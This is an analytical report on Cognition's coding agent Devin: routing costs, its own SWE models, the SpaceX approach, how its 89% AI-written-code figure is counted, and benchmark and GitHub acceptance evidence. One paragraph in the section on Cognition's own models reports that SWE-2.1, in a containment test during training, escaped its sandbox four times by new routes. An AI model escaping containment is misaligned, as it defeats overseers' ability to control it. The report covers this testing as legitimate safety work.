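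More broadly, Wu told Shao that as models improve, engineers need more ways to direct them and inspect the results, so the product around the model matters more. He rejects the idea that AI will become so capable that "nothing else will matter at all". He may well be right about the demand for such products, but other companies could sell them too. OpenAI and Anthropic are also building agents that work across a company's connected apps, and their engineers can copy a useful way of inspecting an agent's work.

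### How routing saves money

Routing means sending each task to a suitable model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team has 100 tasks, 70 easy and 30 hard. An expensive model costs $3 a task and always succeeds. A cheap model costs 50 cents a task and can do only easy tasks. The last two rows of the table assume that the cheap model fails on 10 of the easy tasks, which the expensive model then redoes.

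| How the team handles the tasks | Total cost |
|---|---|
| The costly model does everything | $300 |
| The cheap model does all 70 easy tasks | $125 |
| The cheap model fails on 10 of them | $155 |
| The same, with $20 of an engineer's time lost on each failure | $355 |

If only model costs count, trying the cheap model first is worthwhile unless it fails more than 83% of the time, because each attempt costs so little. If an engineer also has to find the fault, at a cost of $20 per failure, the limit drops to about 11%, which is below the 14% failure rate of the cheap model in the example. Whether routing saves money therefore depends mostly on knowing in advance which tasks the cheap model can do.

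Cognition introduced Devin Fusion in June 2026 to address this problem. It is meant to keep users from paying for a weak model and then for the strong one anyway (AI Engineer, 2026). Fusion runs two agents at once. A leading model plans, interprets unclear requirements, reviews the result and hands well-defined jobs to a cheaper "sidekick". Each agent keeps its own cached record of the session, which avoids the cost of rereading everything when a job is handed over.

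ZenML's *Multi-Model Routing for Cost-Efficient AI Code Generation* (2026) gives examples from Cognition's tests. In a JavaScript update, the sidekick ran a slow set of tests and the cost fell by 62%. Removing an outdated tool from many files, which takes consistency but little judgment, cost 32% less. On a complex web feature, Fusion cost less but produced worse code, because the leading model delegated decisions that needed its judgment. Overall, Fusion cost 35% less than the leading models at a similar score. By late August, Fusion averaged $1.43 per task, compared with $2.68 for Fable 5.1 alone, and scored almost the same.

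These savings are probably smaller in practice. Cognition made the test itself, and the test compares Fusion with using a leading model for everything, which a careful customer may not do. Savings on a test can also be much larger than in ordinary use. The Fable 5.1 update cut the cost per task by 54% on FrontierCode, but Cognition told users to expect savings of 10% to 25% on real work. Cognition's own engineers left the choice of model to the router in 88% of the pull requests they merged, which is better evidence that Fusion is usable.

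Even if the saving is real, Cognition may not keep it as profit. If it charged $2.68 for a task that cost it $1.43, it would keep $1.25. But it advertises Fusion as a way for customers to spend less, and a rival with similar routing would push the price down towards $1.43. Model makers can also route work between their own large and small models, and Anthropic already offers a tool that lets one model call another for guidance.

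### Cognition's own models

Cognition can also cut costs by training its own models. When it announced the May round, its SWE-1.6 was the most used model in Windsurf, which Cognition attributed to the model's low cost and its speed of up to 950 tokens a second. But *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), Cognition's report on the next version, gives SWE-1.6 a FrontierCode score of only 9.4%, compared with 46.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The popularity of SWE-1.6 suggests that much everyday coding doesn't need a leading model.

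The later models are much better, largely because Cognition started from better open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Cognition improves these with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many programming tasks, automatic checks score each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the score as R = S − λC, where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. If λ were 0.1 per dollar, a $2 success would score 0.8 and a $5 success would score 0.5. The model therefore learns to solve the task without wasting steps. Cognition uses a different λ for each effort level that users can choose.

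| Model | Released in 2026 | Starting model | FrontierCode 1.1 score | Starting model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7 | 8 July | Kimi K2.7 | 42.3% | 30.1% |
| SWE-2 | 10 September | Kimi K3 | 50.0% | 44.2% |
| SWE-2 Flash | 4 November | Inkling-Small | 45.5% | 21.5% |

On this test, SWE-2 came within a point of Fable 5.1 at 64% lower cost, but on Terminal-Bench 4, a test from outside Cognition, it scored 27.3% to Fable 5.1's 55.8%. Most of SWE-2's ability also came from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* places K3 itself just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on many tests.

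SWE-2.1, released on 24 November and also trained from Kimi K3, narrowed the gap. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% on the harder FrontierCode 2.0, up from 24.1% for SWE-2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 47.3%, and Google's and OpenAI's models also scored higher than SWE-2.1. Kimi K3.1, Moonshot's own update, scored only 19.9% on FrontierCode 2.0 but beat SWE-2.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.1, by 59.7% to 50.0%. Cognition may have fitted SWE-2.1 too closely to FrontierCode, its own test, but that can't fully explain the lead over K3.1, because SWE-2.1 also clearly beat K3.1 on two other coding tests, ProgramBench and SWE Marathon.

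Moonshot can't withdraw an open-weight model that Cognition has already downloaded, but it could stop publishing new ones. Any competitor can also use the same models. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes how Cursor trained its own coding model from Kimi K2.5. Cognition's advantage therefore has to come from its training data and methods.

A model built on a Chinese one is also hard to sell to some customers, including the US Army and Navy. Cognition wrote on X that such concerns "are real". It said that Kimi K2.7 completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse on human rights grounds, and that it had trained SWE-1.7 specifically to be trustworthy. As an alternative, Cognition later trained SWE-2 Flash from a model by the American company Thinking Machines. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026), the model is three times as fast as SWE-2 at a fifth of the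 price, and beats every American open-weight model on leading tests. It is weaker than SWE-2 on most of the tests Cognition published. Cognition plans to share the weights securely with selected partners and researchers, and believes companies and governments need models they can run on their own machines. Anthropic and OpenAI may be reluctant to share their best models in that way.

Training models also gives Cognition safety problems that it could once leave to its suppliers. SWE-2.1 is good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During training, Cognition ran a test in which the model tried to escape its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. It found new ways out four times, even after staff had searched the setup for weaknesses. Each time, the system alerted researchers, who responded immediately.

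### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor and approach to Cognition

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Five days later, Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had approached Cognition too. Wu replied publicly that Cognition was "not for sale and we haven't been talking". Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Five days after buying Cursor for $60bn, SpaceX tried to buy Cognition* that the two accounts differ slightly. Bloomberg reported that Cognition did not take up the approach, but that the companies were still discussing working together, possibly with Cognition using SpaceX's computers.

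Wu probably meant that there had been no talks about a sale, which is how the Chinese financial news service 财联社 reported his reply in *SpaceX持续瞄准AI编程赛道 据称曾洽谈再收购一家初创公司* (2026). Both accounts could be true if Cognition ignored an offer, or if the companies held separate talks about computing. The approach may also have come before the Cursor deal closed, since the five days are counted to Bloomberg's report, not to the approach itself.

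The Cursor purchase is strong evidence that large companies want coding agents and the customers who use them, but weaker evidence that the business is profitable. SpaceX's AI division had cut jobs and fallen behind rivals in selling to companies, and Elon Musk had told staff that AI revenue would overtake rocket revenue by September. A buyer in that position may pay to save time as well as for future profits. Bloomberg's sources said SpaceX was as interested in Cognition's commercial progress as in its technology.

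Cursor, the best-known company in Cognition's position, now belongs to a model maker. Its investors did very well, but it is no longer evidence that an agent company can last on its own. Cognition gains if customers want a large supplier that no model maker owns. 智东西's *再融200亿！全球最贵AI编程独角兽诞生，三华人创业，超越Cursor* (2026) calls Cognition the most valuable independent AI coding startup in the world. But if Cognition rents computers from SpaceX, it will depend on yet another competitor.

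The approach to Cognition is weaker evidence of its value, because neither side disclosed a price. Cognition was already talking to investors about a valuation of at least $40 billion, and news of a would-be buyer can only have helped those talks. Wu's refusal showed that he expected to do better alone, or at least preferred to stay independent.

### Devin Bots

Cognition launched Devin Bots on 17 November 2026 in answer to Dots and Duet. A Bot manages a team of Devin agents for days or weeks. If an engineer asks for an Android version of an iPhone app, for example, the Bot divides the work among Devin agents and then updates the Android app as the iPhone version changes. It joins the team's Slack as a member, remembers earlier discussions and asks for help when it is stuck.

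Dots and Duet can also manage coding agents, but they are general-purpose products, whereas Cognition built Bots only for software development. Wu's main selling point is again the choice of models. A Bot uses different models for planning, design and operating a computer, and cheaper ones for routine code. Each Bot can have its own budget.

Cognition told Shao that use of Bots grew tenfold in two weeks among dozens of early customers, including the AI companies Decagon and Fireworks AI. That shows interest, but tenfold growth is easy from almost nothing, and AI startups are among the most likely to try such a product. The figures also don't show how many customers will keep paying for an agent that works around the clock. Wu expects developers to watch their costs more closely because Bots do "way more work than before". Unless Cognition's own models can handle most of that work, much of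 what customers pay will go to the companies that make Dots and Duet.

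## What the 89% figure measures

Cognition also cites its own engineering team as evidence that Devin works. In its May announcement, Cognition wrote that Devin commits 89% of the team's code and local agents in Windsurf commit the rest, which would mean that AI agents commit all of the company's new code.

In a post on X the same day, Cognition (2026) gave 89% as Devin's share of pull requests. Wu said that Devin writes more than 90% of the company's internal code, according to The Next Web. A pull request often holds several commits, so the shares of commits and pull requests would match only by coincidence. More likely, Cognition made one count and described it loosely. Wu may have rounded up or seen a later count, since the share was still rising that spring.

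### From 13% to 89% in five months

Devin's share was 13% in December 2025, according to a Cognition chart reproduced in The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation* (2026). The Decoder's caption calls it a share of Cognition's "codebase", but it must be a share of new code. For Devin's share of all existing code to rise from 13% to 89% in five months, the codebase would have had to grow nearly eightfold, with Devin writing every added line.

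Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, a podcast episode with Cognition's Walden Yan, gives two figures in between: 16% in January and 80% in March. The host described them as shares of commits in "all Devin repos" (repositories, which store a program's code and its history), but the episode's written summary uses "Cognition repos", so the scope is uncertain. If the 89% covers only Devin repos, it may leave out the code of the Windsurf editor.

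Wu had expected the change sooner. AIM Research's *Our AI engineer is set to write 50% of the company’s code* reported his May 2025 prediction that Devin would write over half of the company's code by the end of the year. Devin fell far short of that, then passed half within the next three months. Cole Murray, a consultant who built an open-source coding agent and appeared on the podcast with Yan, credits Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He said that around December 2025 such models became able to turn a good specification into a finished pull request with very little friction.

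AI probably wrote most of the other 87% in December as well. Cognition's *Percentage of Code Written*, a guide to Windsurf's statistics from around mid-2025, gives the AI share of new code at Windsurf itself as 94%. Windsurf's engineers joined Cognition that July. Cognition's other engineers may have typed more by hand, but much of the rise from 13% to 89% was probably a move to a cloud agent from local agents rather than from typing by hand. This move still changes how engineers work, because they don't need to watch a cloud agent as it edits.

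### How the counting rule changes the share

Git, the program most teams use to store their code's history, records an author and a committer for each commit. Cognition's user guide lists settings that credit Devin's work to Devin alone, to the user alone, to both as co-authors, or to one as author and the other as committer. Each user chooses a setting unless their company imposes one, so two engineers can give Devin identical jobs and leave different records.

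GitHub's *Commit together with co-authors* (2018) explains that every author named on a commit gets credit, so the shares of Devin and the engineers can also add up to more than 100%. A separate setting determines whether pull requests open under Devin's name or the user's. Windmill's help page *How are AI code agent contributions attributed?* says that its software, which tracks engineers' work, assigns commits to the author name set in Git and pull requests from Devin's bot account to a separate "Devin employee".

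These records can miss many commits. Amplifying (2026), a site that tracks coding agents on public GitHub, counted 0.6 Devin commits for every Devin pull request over eight weeks. A pull request needs at least one commit, so the count must have left many out, probably because Git recorded them under the developer's name. Amplifying also warns that an agent label does not prove that the agent was the only author or worked on its own.

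Rewriting raises another problem. Codeium, as Windsurf was formerly called, counted only what survived. In the example given in Codeium's *The Art of Analytics*, a developer accepts five lines from the AI and changes or deletes three before committing, and the AI gets credit for two. Windsurf's later method works in bytes, which are roughly characters:

AI share = 100 × W / (W + D)

W is the new code from accepted AI results that remains at the commit, and D is the new code the developer typed, including edits to the AI's code. Large copied passages count toward neither.

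Other companies measure AI's share of code differently. JetBrains, which makes code editors, divides committed AI lines by all committed lines. Sourcegraph counted code as it entered the editor, according to its *Percentage of code written (PCW) by Cody*, so lines that a developer deleted a minute later still counted as written by its assistant, Cody. Changing the rules can greatly change the result. Until June 2025, Windsurf left out edits by its agent Cascade, and most customers had an AI share of 30% to 50%. After it began counting those edits, it told customers to expect at least 85%.

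In an invented example, a team merges 60 pull requests in a month. Devin opened 45 of them and made 180 commits, many of them small changes in response to review comments. Engineers opened the other 15, with one large commit each, and made five more commits to rewrite parts of Devin's drafts. Devin's drafts totaled 4,000 lines, and the engineers replaced 1,000 of those. The engineers' own pull requests added 6,000 lines.

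| What counts as Devin's work | Calculation | Devin's share |
|---|---|---|
| Commits under Devin's name | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| The same, if users put their own names on 80 of Devin's commits | 100 of 200 | 50% |
| Pull requests that Devin opened | 45 of 60 | 75% |
| Lines in Devin's drafts, including those that engineers replaced | 4,000 of 10,000 | 40% |
| Lines that Devin wrote and engineers kept | 3,000 of 10,000 | 30% |

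The team could truthfully announce 90% of commits or 30% of surviving lines. Many teams combine all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it, which would lower the 90% to 75%. If Devin also wrote 10,000 lines of documentation, its share of the surviving lines would rise from 30% to 65%.

Cognition did not say how it counted the 89%. Counting commits would probably overstate Devin's share, because Devin makes a new commit each time it responds to a comment. Counting pull requests would avoid that problem but would still give a corrected typo the same weight as a new payment system. Neither method would show how much of each draft the engineers rewrote.

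Even if agents commit all of Cognition's code, people may still type some of it. At Windsurf, people typed about 5% of new code in the Windsurf editor. If the same share holds for the 11% of code that Cognition's local agents commit, engineers type about half a percent of the company's code that way, plus whatever they change in Devin's drafts. Cognition could publish a better count using Agent Trace, an open standard it supports for recording AI contributions alongside human authorship.

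### Who chooses and reviews the work

In Cognition's summary of how it uses Devin to build Devin, people give the agent tasks, review its pull requests and leave it their backlog. Wu described the same division in TechCrunch's *Cognition’s Scott Wu says AI coding agents shouldn’t replace humans* (2026), saying "it should always be up to the human what to do". He rated Devin "somewhere between a junior and a mid-level engineer" and said it mostly does maintenance that programmers dislike, such as updating old software or moving it to another platform.

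That description is hard to reconcile with the 89% figure, unless most of the code written at a company less than three years old is for maintenance. In its post on X, Cognition also credits Devin with building new features, including Devin Review, which checks pull requests, and version 2.0 of Windsurf. Wu was probably describing what customers ask of Devin more than what Cognition does with it.

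People at Cognition do not choose every task individually, either. Yan said the company wants Devin to start investigating every alert and bug report before anyone else does. It has also tried keeping one Devin running continuously as a project manager, with a file of priorities for one product and reminders for the people responsible. In these cases, someone has written a standing instruction, and Devin finds the work that fits it. The resulting commits look the same in Git as commits from a task an engineer planned in detail.

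AI does part of the reviewing too. Devin Review comments on Devin's pull requests, and Devin either fixes the problem or disputes the comment. Since a later update, Devin fixes what it can first and posts only the remaining problems as comments, according to Cognition's release notes. Devin can also send a video of itself testing the change. The podcast's host said that after watching one he wished he could merge from Slack without looking at the code. Human review can therefore mean reading the code closely or glancing at a video, and the 89% includes both.

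Cognition tried building whole products, which it expected to ship, by merging its agents' code automatically without review. Yan said this worked for about two weeks with the best models of December 2025. By then, changing the colour of a button meant finding ten separate versions of it, and any version the team missed would be a slightly different colour. The team decided to review code as it went along.

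The limit may be longer now, because the models have improved. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, according to an essay by Anthropic. The essay also reports that, in a test on past code changes, the company's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, but people or later tests would still have to find the other two-thirds.

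Some of the engineers' most valuable work barely shows up in any count of code. In Devin's early days, searching through files was extremely slow on its remote computers. Yan said that friends who built their own agents later ran into the same problem and worked around it by writing special search indexes. Cognition's engineers found that the computers were fetching files over a network, so every search sent network requests, and the company replaced the file system. An agent that wrote a search index would have been credited with many more lines of code.

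### Whether output rose

Devin's share can rise without the team producing more, for example if engineers hand Devin work they used to do with a local agent.

As evidence of output, Yan said that merged pull requests had grown sevenfold in two or three months, while the number of engineers grew by about 10%. It is unclear whether he meant all pull requests or only Devin's, and the difference is large. Suppose Cognition merged 100 pull requests at the start, and Devin's share of them matched its share of commits, rising from 16% to 80%. If only Devin's grew sevenfold, they went from 16 to 112, the total went from 100 to 140, and pull requests per engineer grew by 27%. If the total grew sevenfold, pull requests per engineer grew more than sixfold.

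The episode's summary refers to "Devin's 7x merged PR growth", which supports the smaller gain. Yan was also speaking from memory, and the two periods may not match. Even the smaller gain would be impressive for a few months, as long as the pull requests did not shrink.

The Windsurf guide offers a rule of thumb based on customers' experience: the gain in speed is about half the AI share, so a team whose AI writes 90% of its code ships software about 45% faster. Engineers also spend time on design, debugging and review, which the share doesn't measure. The AI tends to write the routine parts, while the few lines people write can take disproportionately long. The rule was meant for local agents and doesn't account for the main attraction of cloud agents, which is that one engineer can run several at once.

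In a 2025 analysis, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research guessed that having AI write 90% of code would make engineers less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. A reader objected that committed code at a good company has to be of high quality, and expected at least a fourfold gain. But code can be good enough to merge even if a person would have written it quickly or not bothered to write it, so the quality requirement doesn't establish a large gain.

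### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Honest estimates of how much code AI writes can differ widely depending on which code is counted. Estimates for Anthropic are an example. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was "absolutely true" that AI wrote 90% of the code there, then added that this applied to many teams. Redwood Research put AI's share of merged lines at about 50%, or closer to 90% including scripts that engineers run once and throw away.

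By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026). The Decoder (2026) reported that the company's leaders estimated the share at more than 90% with scripts and experiments included. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in January that AI wrote all of his code, according to Nolan (2026). The company's figure for September was more than 90%, which Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) took from a securities filing.

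Anthropic also published a much lower estimate in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development: Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. Google DeepMind's figure measures human involvement in code changes. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026).

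| Company | Date | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | May 2026 | Committed code that Devin commits | 89% |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Merged code that Claude writes | over 80% |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | AI research and development work that Claude leads | 26% |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Code contributions that Claude writes | over 90% |
| Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Code changes that need a person to steer or contribute | about 88% |

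Google DeepMind's 88% is the share of changes that a person steered or contributed to, which is nearly the opposite of what Cognition's 89% measures. Cognition has given no figure for human involvement, and its engineers could be steering most of the work that Devin commits.

Anthropic's 26% is an estimate that relies on ratings by its own models, and it was rising fast, from under 1% in February. The gap between it and the share of code is consistent with how people and Claude divide decisions in individual sessions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

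Anthropic also reports how much code its engineers ship, which is separate from the share Claude writes. They shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and over 45 times as much in the third quarter, according to the filing. If both figures use the same measure, the volume of code grew more than fivefold between the two quarters, while Claude's share rose only from over 80% to over 90%. Once AI writes nearly all the code, its share can hardly rise further, however much code a company produces.

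### Why Cognition is an unusual test site

Cognition has more reason than most companies to use Devin for everything, because heavy use helps its engineers find faults in the product and gives its sales staff a figure to quote. Redwood Research warned that this kind of use can raise the share of AI-written code without making engineers much more productive. Cognition also sells Windsurf, so the 89/11 split partly reflects which of its products its engineers are working on and testing.

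Cognition's engineers have advantages that customers lack. They can change Devin when it fails on the company's code, and they have also changed the code to suit Devin. Yan said the company rebuilt many core parts so that Devin can run and test them without connecting to live services. He added that older companies have more to change before they can do the same. Knowledge of the code also helps. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

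Money is also less of a constraint for Cognition. The company wrote that one new feature "massively increased our internal token spend" but left far fewer bugs in its pull requests, and that it could not go back. A company with a fixed budget might have to turn such a feature off, and Murray commonly hears of budgets between $1,000 and $5,000 per engineer.

Still, banks and the US military depend on Cognition's product, so merging bad code just to improve a statistic would seriously hurt the company. The 89% is good evidence that expert engineers can build and sell complex software while agents make almost all of the commits. A bank with decades-old code and engineers new to Devin should expect a lower share, at least at first.

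## What outside tests and public code show

Cognition's 89% figure comes from the engineers who build Devin, working on code they adapted to suit it. Outsiders can test Devin on a fixed set of tasks or count how often other programmers accept its changes. Most of the fixed tests are old, and the counts stop in November 2025, six months before the funding round.

### Early tests of Devin

Devin's launch score of 13.86% in March 2024 came from SWE-bench, a test that academic researchers built from real faults in open-source Python projects. For each problem, the agent gets the project's code and a user's description of the fault. Hidden tests then check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works. SWE-bench has 2,294 problems from 12 projects, and three of those projects supply almost two-thirds of them. The web framework Django supplies 850, sympy 386 and the machine-learning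 library scikit-learn 229, according to Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*.

Cognition ran Devin on 570 of the problems, a random quarter, with a limit of 45 minutes for each. Devin solved 79. In a sample of that size, luck could shift the score by about three percentage points either way, far less than Devin's lead over the earlier record of 1.96%. But the comparison favoured Devin, because the model behind that record wrote its answer in one go and couldn't run any code. Much of the improvement probably came from letting a model test its own work, which soon became standard.

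The best-known outside trial was less favorable. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), of the AI research company Answer.AI, gave Devin 20 tasks from their own work and described the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. The tasks included starting new projects, doing research and changing existing code. Devin succeeded at 3 and failed at 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive. In one failure, it spent more than a day trying to set up several applications in a way that the hosting service, Railway, did not support. The testers also couldn't predict which tasks would succeed, which made it hard to use Devin even for the kinds of work it could sometimes do.

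Twenty tasks are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 36%. The testers also chose the tasks and judged the results themselves. Their trial is still good evidence that Devin was unreliable for capable programmers at the end of 2024.

Neither result is strong evidence about the Devin that investors were buying into in May 2026, because Devin changes whenever Cognition puts a better model in it. Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research, told Anthropic that Cognition's internal use of Devin tripled when it added Claude 3.6 Sonnet in late 2024. Cognition has replaced Devin's models many times since.

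No outside organisation appears to have published a similar test of Devin in 2026. Most current tests rank models, while Devin is a product that switches between them. The closest thing to a recent test of Devin is FrontierCode, which Cognition made and runs.

### Why the standard test lost its value

After Devin's launch, SWE-bench Verified became the usual benchmark for coding agents. It is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that programmers had checked for OpenAI. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

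Both faults are hard to avoid when a benchmark is built from public code. The original fixes are on GitHub, so a model may reproduce one from its training data instead of solving the problem. The hidden tests usually come from the same fix and can require details that the task never mentioned, such as the exact wording of an error message. An agent that fixes the bug but words the message differently fails.

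A wrong solution can also pass, because a hidden test may cover only part of the fault. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, in which models with high scores often wrote code that a project's maintainers wouldn't accept. A high score on SWE-bench Verified was therefore poor evidence that a team could use the code.

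Old tests can also become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a command shell, Cognition reported 92.8% for its own SWE-2 and 91.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. But on the much harder Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scored less than half as high as Fable 5.1.

### How FrontierCode grades code

In June 2026, Cognition introduced FrontierCode, its test of whether code is fit to merge. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The first version had 150 tasks from 36 projects.

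Each task has two kinds of criteria. Blockers cover faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the change, such as a wrong result or edits to unrelated files. The other criteria cover qualities such as style and readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

Suppose an agent attempts a task five times. Two attempts fail a blocker and score 0, and the other three score 90%, 80% and 70%. The agent's pass rate is 60%, but its score is (90 + 80 + 70 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 48%. The score equals the pass rate multiplied by the average score of the passing attempts. A score of 45% therefore means at least 45% of the attempts passed every blocker, and probably more.

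Several kinds of check produce these grades. Some run hidden tests on the agent's code. Another runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken program, where they should fail; if they pass, they don't detect the fault. Limits on the size and location of changes catch needless edits. For open-ended tasks, an AI model adapts the hidden tests to the names and wording the agent chose, so that a correct solution doesn't fail for superficial reasons. An AI model also grades qualities that ordinary tests can't measure, such as readability.

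A task from a C++ project shows how strict the blockers can be. The agent had to send every warning through one new function. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. Opus 4.8 failed a blocker and scored zero.

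In a real project, a reviewer could point this out and the agent could correct it in a minute, as in the process that Cognition sells. FrontierCode doesn't count such corrections, so its scores probably understate how well agents perform with an attentive reviewer. They better indicate how much work an engineer can leave to an agent without checking it.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, made the test harder. Compared with version 1.1, the model answers change 67% more files and 89% more lines, in programs that are 25% larger. The tasks have 43% more blockers and include security fixes and speed improvements. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness. For example, if the same bug exists in two places and the instructions mention only one, the agent should fix both.

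In one Terminal-Bench 4.0 task, the agent has to write a faster version of a software library. The instructions list what to include and what to leave out, and require the result to be at least 5,000 times as fast as the original. The task is hard, but the agent doesn't have to guess what the user wants. FrontierCode's instructions are shorter, and the agent has to work out the rest from the code, as a colleague would.

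FrontierCode's standard is also higher than the one some projects apply, so some human contributions would probably score zero. In 80% of the 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers kept finding small errors in the originals. One of Cognition's auditing agents found a security hole in a project's merged code.

The harder version greatly changed the ranking of Cognition's own model:

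| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |

SWE-2 fell from third to sixth of the eight models that Cognition compared. Much of the fall probably reflects a weakness inherited from Kimi K3, the model SWE-2 started from, which lost an even larger share of its score. Cognition may also have fitted SWE-2 to the older version of its own test. SWE-2's successor, SWE-2.1, did much better in November. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score that month, 49.1%, in a comparison that Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

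Cognition has a conflict of interest because it writes and runs the test and sells products that appear in the results. It also keeps the tasks private, which stops models from learning the answers but means outsiders can't check the grades. Other sites that list the scores don't solve this problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, for example, takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard. In Cognition's favour, its competitors hold the top places, and it published a new version of the test on which its own model did much worse.

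FrontierCode also doesn't show how much Devin adds to a model. A model needs a harness, the software that gives it tools and feeds it the results of its actions. Cognition uses several, including Claude Code and Devin. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* lists Claude Code as the harness for Opus 5.5 and Devin for SWE-2, so the difference between their scores could come from the model, the harness or both. Running Opus 5.5 in both harnesses on the same tasks would be more useful, because customers who can buy either product could see what they get from Devin.

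Alberti doesn't rely on test scores when he chooses models. He told Anthropic that Cognition had seen models do brilliantly on a test and then fail as soon as its engineers tried to use them, so the company has its most demanding developers use each new model for a day of real work. That is a sensible way to choose a model, but outsiders can't check the results.

### Devin's pull requests on GitHub

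Public pull requests show how Devin performs on work that wasn't designed as a test. Several studies use AIDev, a collection of pull requests that Li and colleagues assembled from GitHub. It covers Devin, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Because the studies share so much data, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had collected its own.

| Study | Data end in | Requests included | Devin's requests | Devin's acceptance rate |
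|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinna and colleagues | July 2025 | Closed, with a response from someone else | 2,252 | 61.6% |
| Rahman and colleagues | August 2025 | All submitted | 4,827 | about 54% |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | November 2025 | Closed, Python projects only | 1,355 | 37.8% |

All three studies cover projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

In *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (February 2026), Pinna, Gong and colleagues analysed 7,156 pull requests from five agents. They included only closed requests that had received at least one comment or review from someone other than the creator, so that each acceptance reflected some human or automated judgment. Devin had the lowest acceptance rate, at 61.6%, and Codex had the highest, at 77.9%.

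Acceptance rates varied widely by type of task. Across all agents, maintainers accepted 84.0% of routine chores, 82.1% of documentation, 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of attempts to make a program faster. An agent that mostly writes documentation can therefore have a higher acceptance rate than one that builds features, even if it is a worse programmer.

Bug fixes were Devin's main weakness. Maintainers accepted 45.6% of them, compared with 83.0% for Codex and 80.4% for Cursor. The 37-point gap between Devin and Codex is larger than the gap between the easiest and hardest types of task. Devin did better than Codex on testing tasks, 64.7% to 59.6%, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

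Devin was also the only agent whose acceptance rate rose steadily. Pinna and colleagues fitted a straight line to its weekly rates, which rose by 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, or about 24 points in all. The line accounts for only about a third of the variation between weeks (R² = 0.34). New features also made up a growing share of Devin's work, so its ability may have improved more than its acceptance rate did.

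However, the line overstates the improvement for most requests. It rises to about 80%, but maintainers accepted only 68.0% of Devin's requests over the last 11 weeks, when all five agents were active. The gap is probably because a line through weekly rates gives a quiet week as much weight as a busy one. In those 11 weeks, Devin tied with Copilot and was 12 points behind Codex.

*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) uses the larger set of 33,596 requests from which Pinna and colleagues drew theirs. It reports an average of 55% for Devin, counting each type of task equally. Weighting each type by how many requests Devin made gives about 54%. Devin's rate was 71% for documentation, 54% for new features and 43% for bug fixes.

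*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), also from February, gives 55.5% for 4,673 of Devin's requests, 154 fewer than Rahman and colleagues counted. If those 154 were still open, the two results are almost identical.

Copilot's position shows how much these rankings depend on what researchers count. Rahman and colleagues put it last, with 45% of its requests merged, while Pinna and colleagues put it above Devin. Rahman and colleagues divided merged requests by all submitted ones, so unanswered requests counted as failures. Copilot's agent launched only in May 2025 and probably had many unanswered requests when the data ended in August. Devin's low rate for bug fixes is more robust because it appears under both methods.

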